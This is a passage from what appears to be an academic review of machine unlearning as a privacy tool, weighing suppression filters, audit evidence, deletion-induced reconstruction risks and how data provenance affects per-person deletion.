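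A second reply is that imperfect suppression can still prevent most of the harm. Yoon and colleagues accept that not answering is often enough when the only risk is that users will see the information. That is a good argument for a chatbot whose users mostly ask ordinary questions, particularly if the company monitors it and fixes leaks. The argument is weaker for a right that belongs to each person separately. If 10,000 people request deletion, a filter that protects 99% of them still fails 100. The argument is weaker still for a model that anyone can download.

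Judging companies by their efforts also requires evidence of those efforts. A company could use a method that takes little effort, report a good benchmark score and call that reasonable. Thudi and colleagues showed that training records can be forged, so a regulator can't rely on a log alone either. A standard of best efforts would need to specify which tests a company must run, including recovery tests, and let an outsider check them.

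### Whether privacy is the best use

Barez and colleagues call privacy and legal compliance the most viable application of unlearning, ranking it above the control of dangerous capabilities. Cooper and colleagues compare privacy methods with what the law and the public might expect of them, and find that the methods fall short. The two views conflict less than they seem to because they rest on different comparisons.

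Even perfect deletion doesn't necessarily improve privacy overall. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that, for some tasks, an attacker who controls a small number of participants can reconstruct almost all the training data. This holds for any unlearning method that meets a definition satisfied by perfect retraining. For these tasks, honouring some people's deletion requests can expose the people whose data stays in the model.

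How well unlearning serves privacy probably depends most on where the data came from. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its customers' messages knows which messages belong to which account. If it plans for deletion from the start, it can use a version of SISA and retrain only a small part of the system when a customer leaves. Cooper and colleagues observe that deletion laws tend to have a clear scope like this, such as the data linked to a user's account. Text collected from the web isn't sorted by person. A woman whose birthday appears on 100 web pages may have written none of them, and she and the developer may not know where they all are.
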